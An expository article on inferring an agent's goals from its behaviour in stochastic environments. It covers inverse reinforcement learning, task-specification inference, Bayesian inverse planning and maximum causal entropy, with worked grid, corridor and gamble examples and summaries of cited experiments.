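# Inferring an agent's goals from behaviour in stochastic environments

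## Why chance makes goals hard to read from behaviour

Goal inference means working out what an agent, such as a person, an animal or a robot, is trying to achieve from a record of the situations it was in and the actions it took. In a stochastic environment, the same action can have different effects on different occasions, so the record mixes the agent's choices with luck, and the observer has to separate the two. Most methods come from two fields. Inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, is used to find a numerical reward that would make the behaviour sensible. Formal methods, the part of computer science concerned with stating and checking exactly what a system must do, can be used to write a goal as a condition that a course of action either meets or fails.

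*Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) illustrates the difficulty with a picture of an agent moving over a grid of coloured tiles while wind sometimes pushes it downwards. Blue arrows mark the moves the agent intended, and a black arrow marks the path it took. Its task is to reach a yellow tile while avoiding red ones, and it fails. The observer sees no successful attempt and isn't told whether the path is a good or a bad example. Yet anyone who looks at the arrows can make a reasonable guess at the task, and the paper's calculation ranks that same task above its simpler alternatives using only this failed attempt.

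The guess works because intention, action and outcome differ. The intention is to reach yellow without touching red. The action is the move the agent picks at each step, such as "right". The outcome is the tile it lands on, which may be below the one it aimed for. In still air, the agent lands where it aimed, so an observer could infer the action from the outcome or the outcome from the action. In wind, an agent can fail despite choosing good moves, or reach yellow despite a mistake.

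A fourth ingredient is the agent's belief about what its actions will do. Vazquez-Chanlatte's doctoral thesis, *Specifications from Demonstrations* (2022), adopts a definition of purposeful behaviour with three parts: a desire for some future state of affairs, a belief that a certain course of behaviour will bring it about, and the behaviour itself. An action is therefore evidence of a desire only in combination with the belief. An agent that thinks the air is still will readily walk along the edge of the red tiles, even if it wants to avoid them. If an agent that knows about the wind takes the same walk, it probably does not mind red very much.

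### The parts of the model

To illustrate their definitions, Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia shrink the grid to two tiles by two and let the agent move only right or down. Suppose the agent starts at the top left, and the bottom right tile is yellow, the bottom left red and the top right plain.

A *state* describes everything about the present situation that affects what can happen next. On this grid, it is the tile the agent stands on. An *action* is a move the agent can choose. The *transition model*, also called the dynamics, gives the probability of each next state for each present state and action, written $\Pr(s' \mid s, a)$. Three fair coins determine the wind. When all three come up zero, which happens one time in eight, the agent moves down even if it chose "right". So from the start, "right" leads to the plain tile with probability 7/8 and to the red tile with probability 1/8, while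 "down" always leads to the red tile. A move off the edge leaves the agent where it is.

The specification-inference papers call this combination of states, starting point, actions and transition probabilities a probabilistic automaton. Elsewhere in automata theory, the same name means a machine that assigns probabilities to words. The automaton in these papers amounts to a one-and-a-half-player game, in which the agent chooses a move and the result is then drawn at random. The environment counts as the half player because it has no goal.

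A *trace* is a recorded sequence of actions and the states that followed them, so it corresponds to the blue arrows and the black arrow together. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, for instance "go right from the top left tile nine times out of ten". In the simplest definition, the situation is the current state, but Vazquez-Chanlatte lets the policy depend on the whole path so far, because an observer has no reason to think that a demonstrator ignores the past. A trace is a *demonstration* if its agent was trying to achieve the goal that the observer wants to infer, even if the agent failed.

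The agent's goal can take two forms. One is a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each state, such as 1 for yellow, −1 for red and 0 for the others. The agent tries to maximize the expected sum of these numbers over the trace. A transition model with a reward function is a *Markov decision process*, or MDP, if the next state depends only on the present state and action.

A *task specification* is instead the set of traces that count as success. With two actions, four tiles and two steps, there are $(2 \times 4)^2 = 64$ sequences of action and state, including ones that cannot happen. "Reach yellow by the second step and never touch red" picks out 20 of them. Only one of the 20 can happen on this grid, which is moving right to the plain tile and then down to yellow. The rest involve jumps that the transition model rules out, but the specification still includes them because it defines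 only what counts as success. One can turn a specification into a reward by assigning 1 at the end of a successful trace and 0 otherwise. Such a reward may depend on the order of events, as in "after stepping on a blue tile, touch a brown one before going to yellow", which a number attached to each tile cannot express without added memory.

### The inverse problem

The ordinary, forward problem starts from a goal and a transition model and asks for a good policy. The inverse problem starts from behaviour. As Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia set it up, the observer has a transition model $M$, a collection of traces $X$, a class $\Phi$ of possible specifications, and a prior $D$, which is a probability for each specification before any trace comes in. The answer is the specification with the highest product of fit and prior:

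$$\varphi^* \in \arg\max_{\varphi \in \Phi} \; \Pr(X \mid M, \varphi) \cdot \Pr_D(\varphi)$$

The problem has the same form for reward functions, with a class of rewards in place of $\Phi$. The class has to be restricted, because even the 64 sequences above allow $2^{64}$ different specifications (about 18 billion billion), and nearly all of them are arbitrary lists that nobody would recognise as a task. An observer may also keep a probability for every candidate, not just the best one. Vazquez-Chanlatte prefers this because several tasks will often explain the same behaviour about equally well.

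Calculating $\Pr(X \mid M, \varphi)$, the probability that an agent pursuing $\varphi$ would have produced these traces, also requires a model of how the agent chooses. Suppose that the agent picks the better move nine times out of ten, and that on its first step it chooses "right" and the wind drops it on the red tile. "Right" is the better first move if the goal is to reach yellow while avoiding red, but "down" is better if the goal is to reach red, because it cannot fail.

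| What the observer records | Probability if the goal is yellow, avoiding red | Probability if the goal is red |
|---|---|---|
| The choice of "right" and the landing on red | 0.9 × 1/8 = 0.1125 | 0.1 × 1/8 = 0.0125 |
| The landing on red only | 0.1125 + 0.1 = 0.2125 | 0.0125 + 0.9 = 0.9125 |

The agent is standing on red, even though the evidence favours the view that it wanted to avoid red by nine to one. An observer who recorded only the tile the agent is standing on would favour the opposite view by more than four to one.

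The factor of 1/8 for the bad luck appears in both entries of the first row and cancels. An unlucky gust therefore does not count against one goal more than another once the observer has seen the action. The transition model matters earlier, when the observer works out which move was better. If the wind blew every time, both moves would lead to red and the choice between them would carry no information about the goal. If the observer wrongly believed that "right" usually led to red, the same choice would mislead them.

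### Demonstrations are not labelled examples

Computer scientists have long studied a similar problem, grammatical inference, in which a learner receives strings labelled as belonging or not belonging to a formal language and has to find a grammar or automaton for it. One could treat a task specification as such a language and traces as its strings. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia identify the dynamics model as the difference between the two problems. The goal alone determines a string's label, but a demonstration also depends on the agent's choices and on chance in the environment.

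The failed trace in the windy grid is a poor labelled example with either label. If it were labelled a success, the learner would have to accept a specification that the path satisfies, and so reject the true one. If it were labelled a failure, the learner would exclude every specification that the path satisfies, but an enormous number of others would remain, with no preference for yellow tiles over any other target. Treated as a demonstration, the trace needs no label, and the learner can compare the moves the agent made with those it could have made instead.

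Vazquez-Chanlatte argues that this can sometimes let a learner single out a task with confidence from a few unlabelled demonstrations. Conventional wisdom in grammatical inference holds that a learner cannot identify regular languages, the ones that a finite automaton can recognise, from positive examples alone. He acknowledges that his learner does not aim to identify the language exactly, only to produce a distribution of belief that he hopes concentrates on the right one. The learner also relies on the transition model and the model of choice in place of labels, so an error in either carries over into the inferred goal.

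### What optimality alone leaves open

Without a model of choice, the observer could look for goals that make the behaviour optimal, but some goals make all behaviour optimal. If the reward is zero in every state, every trace adds up to zero, so every policy has an expected reward of zero and is optimal. The agent in the wind was acting optimally under this reward, as would an agent that headed for the red tile or walked in circles. Any constant reward has the same effect when all traces are of equal length. A specification that accepts every trace, or one that accepts none, also makes every policy optimal.

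Mathematicians call a problem well-posed when a solution exists, is unique, and changes continuously with the data, a definition that *Inverse stochastic optimal controls* (2020) traces to Hadamard. Inferring a reward from optimality alone does not give a unique solution, however much data is available. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, credit Russell's *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998) with observing that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward.

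The other extreme is a goal that fits the recorded behaviour too closely. Vazquez-Chanlatte points out that in a world without chance, a reward of 1 for exactly the recorded traces and 0 for everything else makes only those traces optimal. This reward explains the data perfectly but is useless for predicting what the agent would do anywhere else. Wind partly prevents this, because an agent can complete some of the recorded paths more reliably than others, so they can no longer all be optimal. But wind doesn't rule out a reward of zero everywhere, which still makes all behaviour optimal.

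Optimality is also too weak because, even if the observer knew the reward, many policies might be optimal under it, and these can lead to very different predictions. If the reward is always zero, for example, every policy is optimal, so the agent could move at random or always go right. The observer therefore needs a rule that turns each candidate goal into definite probabilities for actions. The usual rule is the principle of maximum causal entropy, which selects the most random policy that matches the data, with the restriction that actions cannot depend on future chance events.

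Such a rule removes the zero reward's unfair advantage. An agent with nothing to gain would choose uniformly at random, so it would go right from the first tile half the time. The probability of the observed first step is then 0.5 × 1/8 = 0.0625, compared with 0.1125 under the goal of reaching yellow and avoiding red, a ratio of 1.8 to one in that goal's favour. One step is weak evidence, but ten choices of the same kind, each the better move for that goal, would raise the ratio to about 357 to one. The zero reward remains a candidate, but it now becomes less probable as the agent makes more purposeful choices.

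### Origins

Control theory calls the inverse question inverse optimal control. *Fitting a Linear Control Policy to Demonstrations with a Kalman Constraint* (2020) dates it to Kalman's work of 1964, which gave a necessary and sufficient condition for a linear control rule to be optimal in a linear system with quadratic costs. Kalman took the control rule as given, so he did not have to estimate it from noisy records. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, applied the question to MDPs. They characterised all the reward functions under which a given policy is optimal, called the excess of solutions "degeneracy", and proposed to choose among them by favouring rewards under which the observed policy outperforms others by the widest margin. They also treated the case in which the observer has only a finite set of traces. Work on goals expressed as success conditions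 followed in 2017 and 2018. Kasenberg and Scheutz searched for formulas of temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events, that an optimal agent would violate less often than a random one. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, defined the problem for sets of traces and gave each candidate a probability. They had stochastic environments in mind, but their formula suited only worlds without chance, or agents that fix their whole sequence of actions in advance. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia removed that restriction in 2019, using the failed walk through the wind as their opening example.

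## Scoring a possible goal against observed behaviour

To score a candidate goal, the observer calculates how probable the recorded trace would be if the agent were pursuing it. A trace alternates between the agent's choices and their results, so its probability is a product of two kinds of term. If $\pi_g$ is the policy of an agent with goal $g$, Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia give the probability of a trace $\xi$ as

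$$\Pr(\xi \mid M, \pi_g) = \prod_{t} \pi_g(a_t \mid s_t)\,\cdot\,\Pr(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The policy term $\pi_g(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that an agent with goal $g$ would choose the recorded action. The transition term $\Pr(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ is the probability that the action would lead to the recorded next state. For several independent traces, the observer multiplies their probabilities.

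When the observer compares $g$ with another goal $h$, the transition terms cancel, as the 1/8 for the gust of wind did on the grid:

$$\frac{\Pr(\xi \mid M, \pi_g)}{\Pr(\xi \mid M, \pi_h)} = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi_g(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_h(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

This works if the observer sees the actions and the chance of each result doesn't depend on the goal. The dynamics then matter only through the two policies.

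### A corridor with unreliable moves

Suppose an agent in the middle of a corridor wants to reach either the left or the right end, and the observer initially considers the two goals equally likely. The agent picks the move towards its goal with probability 0.9. Each move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise takes the agent the opposite way. The agent chooses "left" but lands on the right.

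An observer who sees both the choice and the landing assigns them a probability of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 under the left goal and 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 under the right goal. The left goal therefore has a probability of 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.02) = 0.9. This probability would be the same if the move had succeeded, because 0.8 would replace 0.2 in both products.

An observer who sees only the landing has to consider both choices that could have led there. Under the left goal, the probability of landing on the right is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26. Under the right goal, it is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The left goal now has a probability of only 0.26. In general, the probability of a sequence of states without actions is

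$$\Pr(s_{0:T} \mid M, \pi_g) = \prod_{t} \sum_{a} \pi_g(a \mid s_t)\,\Pr(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a)$$

Here the transition terms are weighted differently under each goal, so they no longer cancel. The observer needs the transition model both to work out what the agent would choose under each goal and to infer what it probably did choose. The two observers would agree if moves always succeeded, because the landing would then reveal the choice. If moves succeeded only half the time, the landing would carry no information about the choice, and the probability of the left goal would stay at 0.5 however well the agent chose.

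An observer who cannot see the agent's actions also takes longer to infer its goal. An agent heading left that faces this choice repeatedly chooses "left" 90% of the time but lands on the left only 74% of the time. On average, seeing a choice adds about 3.5 times as much to the log odds as seeing a landing does, so an observer who sees only the landings needs about 3.5 times as many steps to become equally sure.

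### Inverse planning

The 0.9 in the corridor was simply given. To score real behaviour, the observer needs a rule that turns a goal and a transition model into probabilities for actions. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, proposed such a rule as an account of how people read each other's intentions. They call the approach inverse planning, because the observer has a model of how goals lead to plans and runs it backwards. The agent first works out $Q_g(s,a)$, the expected value of the state that an action leads to, minus the cost of the action. It then chooses with probability

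$$\pi_g(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta Q_g(s,a)}$$

where $\beta$ is the rationality coefficient. At zero the agent chooses at random, and as $\beta$ increases it becomes more and more likely to choose the best action. The observer combines the resulting likelihood with a prior over goals using Bayes' rule.

The corridor example shows how the dynamics affect the score through the agent's planning. Suppose the agent has one move and reaching the goal is worth 1. For an agent with the left goal, "left" is worth 0.8 and "right" 0.2, and a $\beta$ of about 3.66 gives the example's 0.9 probability of choosing "left". If moves succeeded with probability 0.6, the two values would be 0.6 and 0.4, and the same agent would choose "left" with probability 0.68. The transition terms would still cancel, but the choice would be weaker evidence because it would make less difference to whether the agent reached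 its goal. If moves succeeded only one time in five and the agent knew this, choosing "left" would be more likely to move it right, so the same choice would count against the left goal.

Baker and colleagues tested their model against an infant experiment by Gergely, Csibra and colleagues. One group of infants watched a circle jump over an obstacle to reach another object, while a second group watched the same curved path without the obstacle. Both groups then saw the circle take either a straight or a curved path with no obstacle in the way. The first group looked longer at the curved path, a sign of surprise, and the second group looked equally long at both. The model reproduces this pattern because the goal it infers from the first curved path depends on whether there was an obstacle. With an obstacle, the curve is an efficient route to the object, so the model predicts a straight path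 once the obstacle is gone. Without one, the curve makes sense only if the circle's goal also included passing through some point on the way, so another curved path is about as likely as a straight one.

In *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe showed 16 adults animations of a mouse running to a piece of cheese in a box with one internal wall. In one condition, all four paths were fairly direct. In the other, the mouse always ran to an unmarked point in the middle first. The first animation was the same in both conditions, and all eight paths passed through the unmarked point, so the mouse could always have been aiming either for the cheese alone or for the point and then the cheese. After each animation, participants rated which of two new paths the mouse would take. Those in the second condition expected the direct path at first but became more confident of the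 detour with every animation, as we would expect if people start with a prior favouring simple goals and multiply it by the likelihoods. The researchers then tested several versions of their model on judgements people made during and after a path.

The model allows for chance, but every move succeeds in the simulated worlds, so an observer can infer the actions from the path. Verma and Rao (2005), in *Graphical Models for Planning and Imitation in Uncertain Environments*, tested goal inference in a maze where moves sometimes fail. Their observer never sees the teacher's actions, and its readings of the teacher's position are correct only about 85% of the time. It has a policy for each of three possible goals and sums over the possible values of everything it can't see. In one run, the teacher took a detour and stopped short of its goal, and the observer still ranked that goal first. In another,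 the observer lost sight of the teacher for several steps and kept moving towards the places most likely to contain a goal. These are single runs in a seven-by-seven maze, so they show that the calculation works but not how often it gives the right answer.

### Failed and abandoned plans

An agent can fail because of a bad plan as well as bad luck, and a bad plan affects the policy terms. The exponential rule treats a long detour as a series of independent mistakes. If each step goes wrong one time in ten, a detour of six wrong steps has a probability of one in a million. If the agent instead plans such a detour one time in ten and then carries it out, the detour has a probability of one in ten.

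*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models an agent's mistakes as the result of limited planning. The agent searches for a plan until it has examined a certain number of states, a limit drawn at random. It then follows a partial plan towards the most promising state it found, and plans again when the plan runs out or something unexpected happens. The observer uses an algorithm called Sequential Inverse Plan Search, which keeps a collection of hypotheses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan. With every new observation, the algorithm extends the plans that have run out and gives more weight to the hypotheses that best fit it. It sometimes also reintroduces goals it had dropped, in case they have become plausible again. Because the modelled agent plans as it acts, the observer doesn't have to calculate a complete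 policy for every goal in advance.

One of their test worlds is a maze with locked doors, single-use keys and three gems. In one trace, the agent heads for the blue gem and uses its only key on the nearest door. It should have collected two more keys first, and now it can never reach the gem. The algorithm still ends up rating the blue gem as the most likely goal. Some earlier methods of plan recognition cannot do this, because they assume that the agent's goal is always achievable. In a second trace, the agent sets off without a key it needs and has to turn back. The algorithm then switches from the yellow gem to the blue one, while a baseline with the exponential rule continues to rate yellow as more likely because it treats the return as noise. The baseline follows the set-up in *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009).

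In a pilot study, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared both methods with the judgements of eight people on ten traces, six of them inefficient or failed. The correlation with the average judgement was 0.89 for their algorithm and 0.51 for the baseline. The researchers chose the traces to show conspicuous mistakes.

The new agent model is faster than the baseline and gives the true goal a higher probability, but it is not clearly better at picking the right goal late in a trace. Three quarters of the way through, it ranked the true goal first in 74% of the problems in the gem maze, 91% in a block-stacking task with five goals and 87% in a computer-intrusion task with 20 goals. The baseline scored 33%, 56% and 5%, mainly because its planning calculation did not finish in such large worlds. A version of the baseline that was told in advance which states the agent would visit, and could concentrate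 on those, scored 80%, 96% and 100%. At the same stage of the block-stacking task, however, the new model gave the true goal a probability of 0.90, compared with 0.45 for that version. The new model also worked on traces from five people, scoring 79% in the gem maze and 73% in the block-stacking task, although nobody knew how those people planned.

All of these worlds are deterministic. The modelled agent can cope with some randomness by replanning after an unexpected outcome, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave environments with random transitions to future work.

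### Goal recognition without a hand-written model

In inverse planning, someone has to write down the transition model. But if the actions are visible, the observer needs only the policy terms and could learn them directly, as recent work on goal recognition (picking the agent's goal from a fixed list) does.

Mantik, Dann and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Goal Recognition*, build on a method that trains an agent for each candidate goal by trial and error in the environment. Training produces a value for each action in each state, and from these values a policy $\pi_g$. The earlier method then measures the distance between this policy and the observed behaviour using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The observed behaviour gives probability 1 to each recorded action, so the distance reduces to

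$$\sum_t -\log \pi_g(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The goal with the smallest distance therefore has the largest product of policy terms, so the method ranks goals in the same order as the factorised likelihood without using the transition probabilities. Mantik and colleagues replace the distance with Bayes' rule, which also gives a probability for each candidate goal and allows a prior.

They also extend the candidates to include preferences, beliefs and ability, and report that recognising these can make goal recognition more accurate. They model ability as the chance that an action succeeds, using the formula behind chess ratings. An agent whose rating equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time, and one rated 400 points higher succeeds ten times out of eleven. Candidates of different ability therefore have different transition probabilities, so these terms no longer cancel when the candidates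 are compared. A failure favours the lower-rated of these two agents by 5.5 to one. A score that uses only the policy terms misses this evidence and can detect ability only through what the agent chooses to attempt.

Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2026), in *GRAIL*, learn a policy for each goal from demonstrations, so the policy includes the demonstrators' habits. Their example is a person who always walks to the grocery shop through a park to the north, though a route that starts eastwards is just as short. If this person sets off to the east, an observer who assumes only that people take efficient routes will consider the shop and the person's workplace equally likely, but one who has seen earlier walks will favour the workplace.

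In a simulated grid, researchers inserted pointless turns before each of the agent's actions and tested whether its goal could be recognised from the first part of the trace. With six goals and 30% of the trace visible, the simplest version of their new method reached an F1-score, a combined measure of precision and recall, of 0.84, compared with 0.57 for an older method that learns from rewards. With two goals and 10% visible, the older method scored slightly higher, at 0.83 against 0.80. The scores varied a lot between tasks, and each goal had only seven training traces and three test traces. When agents consistently preferred certain routes, the new method was almost always right, while the older one was close to chance.

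The score in *GRAIL* is the average squared difference between the action a policy recommends and the action the agent took. It is quick to calculate, but in general it isn't a likelihood and gives no probabilities for the goals. Learning policies without a model also has a drawback. Baker and colleagues had already objected that policies learned by earlier methods of this kind do not show how the agent would adapt if the environment changed. If a wall were built across the park, the recorded walks would be a poor guide, but a planner with a transition model could work out the new route.

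### Maximum entropy over traces

Baker and colleagues assumed the exponential rule. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Ziebart, Maas and colleagues derived a related rule from the principle of maximum entropy, which is to choose the most spread-out probability distribution that agrees with the known facts. Entropy measures the spread of a distribution $P$ over traces as $-\sum_\xi P(\xi)\log P(\xi)$. The known facts are the average features of the demonstrations, such as the miles of motorway and the number of left turns in a driver's routes.

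Let $f(\xi)$ be the feature totals of a trace and $\tilde f$ their average over the demonstrations. The task is to maximise the entropy while keeping $\sum_\xi P(\xi) f(\xi) = \tilde f$ and $\sum_\xi P(\xi) = 1$. Attaching a multiplier $\theta$ to the first condition and $\mu$ to the second, and setting the derivative for each $P(\xi)$ to zero, gives

$$-\log P(\xi) - 1 + \theta \cdot f(\xi) + \mu = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad P(\xi) = \frac{e^{\theta \cdot f(\xi)}}{Z}$$

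where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The multipliers act as reward weights, which the observer has to fit to the data, and $R(\xi) = \theta \cdot f(\xi)$ is the total reward of the trace. Traces with equal reward are equally probable, and each extra unit of reward makes a trace about 2.7 times as probable.

Maximum entropy over traces differs from applying the exponential rule to one action at a time. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B. Two of them share their first road, and the third is separate from the start. An agent that chooses a first road by the value of the best route beyond it would pick each road half the time, so it would take the third route half the time and each of the other two a quarter of the time. Maximum entropy over traces gives each route a probability of one third.

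Ziebart and colleagues tested the idea on 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They predicted the routes of 7,403 held-out trips from the start and destination. The predicted and actual routes overlapped for 78.8% of the distance, compared with 77.3% for the action-by-action rule. The overlap was 77.7% when they used that rule only to learn the rewards of roads and then predicted the route with the highest total reward. Their method also gave the actual routes a higher probability than the action-by-action rule did. But they modelled the road network as deterministic, so the test supports only the deterministic formula.

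For stochastic environments, they weighted each trace by the probability of its chance events:

$$P(\xi) \approx \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z} \prod_t \Pr(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

This approximation assumes that randomness has a limited effect on behaviour. The formula resembles the factorised likelihood, but the exponential covers the whole trace, including chance outcomes. The formula therefore gives lucky outcomes a higher probability than the transition model does.

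### Maximum causal entropy

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, removed this distortion by keeping the transition probabilities fixed and spreading out only the agent's choices. The probability of the actions $A$, *causally conditioned* on the states $S$, is

$$P(A \,\|\, S) = \prod_t P(A_t \mid S_{1:t}, A_{1:t-1})$$

The causally conditioned probability $P(A \,\|\, S)$ lets each action depend only on the states up to that moment. An ordinary conditional probability would condition each action on all the states $S_{1:T}$, including future ones. Causal entropy is the expected value of $-\log P(A \,\|\, S)$, and the maximum causal entropy principle is to maximise it while matching the average features of the demonstrations.

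The multipliers again turn the features into a reward $r(s) = \theta \cdot f(s)$, so the modelled agent maximises expected reward plus causal entropy. One can solve this from the last choice backwards. Suppose that each action $a$ in a state is worth $Q(a)$. The agent then maximises $\sum_a \pi(a)\,[Q(a) - \log \pi(a)]$. The solution is $\pi(a) = e^{Q(a)} / \sum_b e^{Q(b)}$, and putting it back into the sum gives a value of $\log \sum_a e^{Q(a)}$. At the choice before that, the agent cannot select its next state, so it has to average this value over the states that might follow. Repeating the argument gives the *soft Bellman equations*:

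$$Q(s,a) = r(s) + \sum_{s'} \Pr(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

$$V(s) = \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}, \qquad \pi(a \mid s) = e^{Q(s,a) - V(s)}$$

At the end of the trace, $V$ is the reward of the final state. In the ordinary Bellman equation, which describes an optimal agent, $V(s)$ is the highest $Q(s,a)$. Here, the logarithm of the sum replaces that maximum with a softened one. Multiplying all rewards by a larger rationality coefficient brings the softened maximum closer to the true one and the policy closer to optimal.

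The equations also solve the problem with the three routes. The road shared by two of the routes gets an extra $\log 2$ for the later choice between them, so the agent takes it two thirds of the time and each route again has probability one third.

Ziebart and colleagues also prove a guarantee for prediction that the 2008 formula lacks. Suppose an opponent can pick any behaviour with the observed average features, and the predictor's penalty for each action is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that action. If the states are drawn one at a time from a known distribution, the maximum causal entropy policy minimises the worst penalty the opponent can cause.

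### One gamble under both principles

Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 1, while a gamble gives 4 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. The gamble's average reward is 0.4, so a perfectly rational agent would never take it. Let the rationality coefficient be 1.

In the 2008 formula, the safe trace has a weight of $e^1 = 2.72$. Winning the gamble has a weight of $0.1 \times e^4 = 5.46$, and losing it a weight of $0.9 \times e^0 = 0.9$. The agent therefore gambles with probability (5.46 + 0.9) / (2.72 + 5.46 + 0.9) = 0.70. If it gambles, its probability of winning under the formula is 5.46 / 6.36 = 0.86, though the true chance is 0.1.

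In the soft Bellman equations, the safe action has $Q = 1$ and the gamble has $Q = 0.1 \times 4 = 0.4$. The agent gambles with probability $e^{0.4}/(e^{0.4} + e^1) = 0.35$, and wins one time in ten when it does.

| Rationality coefficient | Probability of gambling, 2008 formula | Probability of gambling, causal entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.14 |
| 10 | more than 0.999 | 0.002 |

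Making the agent more rational makes the error worse, because the 2008 formula then puts more weight on the winning trace. One can see why by writing that formula as a backward calculation too:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s) + \log \sum_{s'} \Pr(s' \mid s,a)\, e^{V(s')}$$

The average of $V$ has become the logarithm of an average of exponentials, which the best outcomes dominate. For the gamble, it comes to 1.85 instead of 0.4. Ziebart and colleagues described this in 2010 as an agent that can choose its next state by accepting a penalty of $\log \Pr(s' \mid s,a)$. The agent in the example accepts a penalty of 2.3 to get the prize of 4, although in reality it can't choose the outcome.

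This error can reverse a conclusion about an agent's goals. Suppose the agent takes the safe action, and an observer wants to know whether it cares about these payoffs or is indifferent and chooses at random. Under causal entropy, an agent that cares would play safe with probability 0.65, so the choice is mild evidence that it cares. The 2008 formula puts that probability at only 0.30, which makes the same choice evidence of indifference.

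The exact expression that the 2008 formula approximates has a different flaw, which is that it describes an agent that can see the future. It averages the deterministic formula over every possible set of results, as if chance had settled them before the agent acted. The agent then gambles with probability 0.95 if it is going to win and 0.27 if it is going to lose, or 0.34 overall. The overall figure is close to the causal answer at this rationality coefficient. At a coefficient of 10, however, this agent would gamble about 10% of the time, almost always when it was going to win, whereas an agent without foresight would hardly ever gamble.

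The problem disappears when each action has only one possible result, because the average then has a single term and both backward calculations are the same. Each policy term becomes $e^{r(s_t) + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)}$. When these terms are multiplied along a trace, the intermediate $V$ terms cancel, leaving $e^{R(\xi) - V(s_0)}$. This is the formula for maximum entropy over traces, with $Z = e^{V(s_0)}$.

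Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia say that ordinary maximum entropy is appropriate in one other case, when an agent fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance. The agent's actions then cannot depend on future states, so causal entropy equals the ordinary entropy of its plans. But ordinary maximum entropy is appropriate here only if the observer scores each plan by its expected reward. The gamble is a one-step plan fixed in advance, and the 2008 formula still gives 0.70 because it scores the plan together with its chance outcome.

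Verma and Rao's maze experiment shows that this kind of optimism can make a planner fail more often. They compared two ways of choosing a fixed sequence of moves. The first picks the moves and the resulting path together, as the single most probable way of reaching the goal. The second picks the moves with the best chance of success over all possible paths. When each kind of slip had a probability of 0.02, the methods succeeded 62% and 63% of the time, respectively. At 0.1, the success rates were 16% and 47%. If the goal is three moves away and five moves are allowed, the first method makes three moves and then stays put, while the second keeps trying to move towards the goal in case an earlier move failed.

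An agent that sees where it lands can do better than either, and the observer should expect it to. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia point out that, in the windy grid, ordinary maximum entropy underweights the chance of slipping and so does not predict that the agent will correct its course after a slip.

Ziebart and colleagues compared the two models in 2010 using a game of pursuit and evasion. Three agents moved around a four-by-four grid, and each liked or disliked sharing a cell with each of the others. Their moves succeeded with probabilities between 0.2 and 1. The researchers fitted both models to five traces of 40 steps and used them to predict the actions in a sixth. The causal model predicted consistently better across six versions of the game. Neither model exactly matched how the simulated agents made decisions, because the agents chose optimally for a time horizon drawn at random.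 The agents did, however, know the true chances of success.

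## Learning a reward function, and how far behaviour determines it

In the pursuit game, Ziebart and colleagues had to fit reward weights to the recorded traces before they could predict anything. Fitting a reward to behaviour in this way is called inverse reinforcement learning. The observer searches among all rewards of some form, usually $r(s) = \theta \cdot f(s)$ with unknown weights $\theta$, rather than comparing a short list of goals. A learned reward should be more useful than a learned policy when the environment changes, because the observer can plan again with the new transition probabilities. However, behaviour often does not determine the reward well enough for this to work.

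### Fitting the weights

Suppose an agent chooses once between two actions, $a$ and $b$. Action $a$ takes it to a place G with probability 0.8, and $b$ with probability 0.2. Otherwise it ends up elsewhere. Over many traces, the agent picks $a$ 75% of the time. Assume for now that it cares only about reaching G. The reward function then has one feature, equal to 1 in G and 0 elsewhere, and one weight to find.

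Maximum causal entropy IRL finds the weights by repeated correction:

1. Guess the weights, for instance zero.
2. Solve the soft Bellman equations to get the policy of an agent with those weights.
3. Work out the feature totals that this policy would produce on average.
4. Subtract them from the average totals in the demonstrations.
5. Raise each weight in proportion to its shortfall, or lower it if there is an excess, and go back to step 2.

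Step 2 works backwards from the end of the trace and step 3 works forwards from the start. If $d_t(s)$ is the probability of being in state $s$ at time $t$, then

$$d_{t+1}(s') = \sum_{s,a} d_t(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)\,\Pr(s' \mid s,a)$$

and the expected totals are $\sum_t \sum_s d_t(s) f(s)$. The transition model therefore enters the calculation twice, once when the modelled agent plans and once when the observer predicts where the plan will lead.

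In the example, an agent that picks $a$ 75% of the time reaches G with probability 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65. If each correction is ten times the shortfall, the search goes as follows.

| Round | Weight on G | Predicted share of $a$ | Predicted chance of reaching G | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 0.500 | 0.150 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 71% | 0.627 | 0.023 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 74% | 0.643 | 0.007 |
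| 4 | 1.80 | 75% | 0.648 | 0.002 |

The weight converges to 1.83. At that value, the expected advantage of $a$ is 0.6 × 1.83 = 1.10, which is the natural logarithm of the three-to-one odds the observer recorded.

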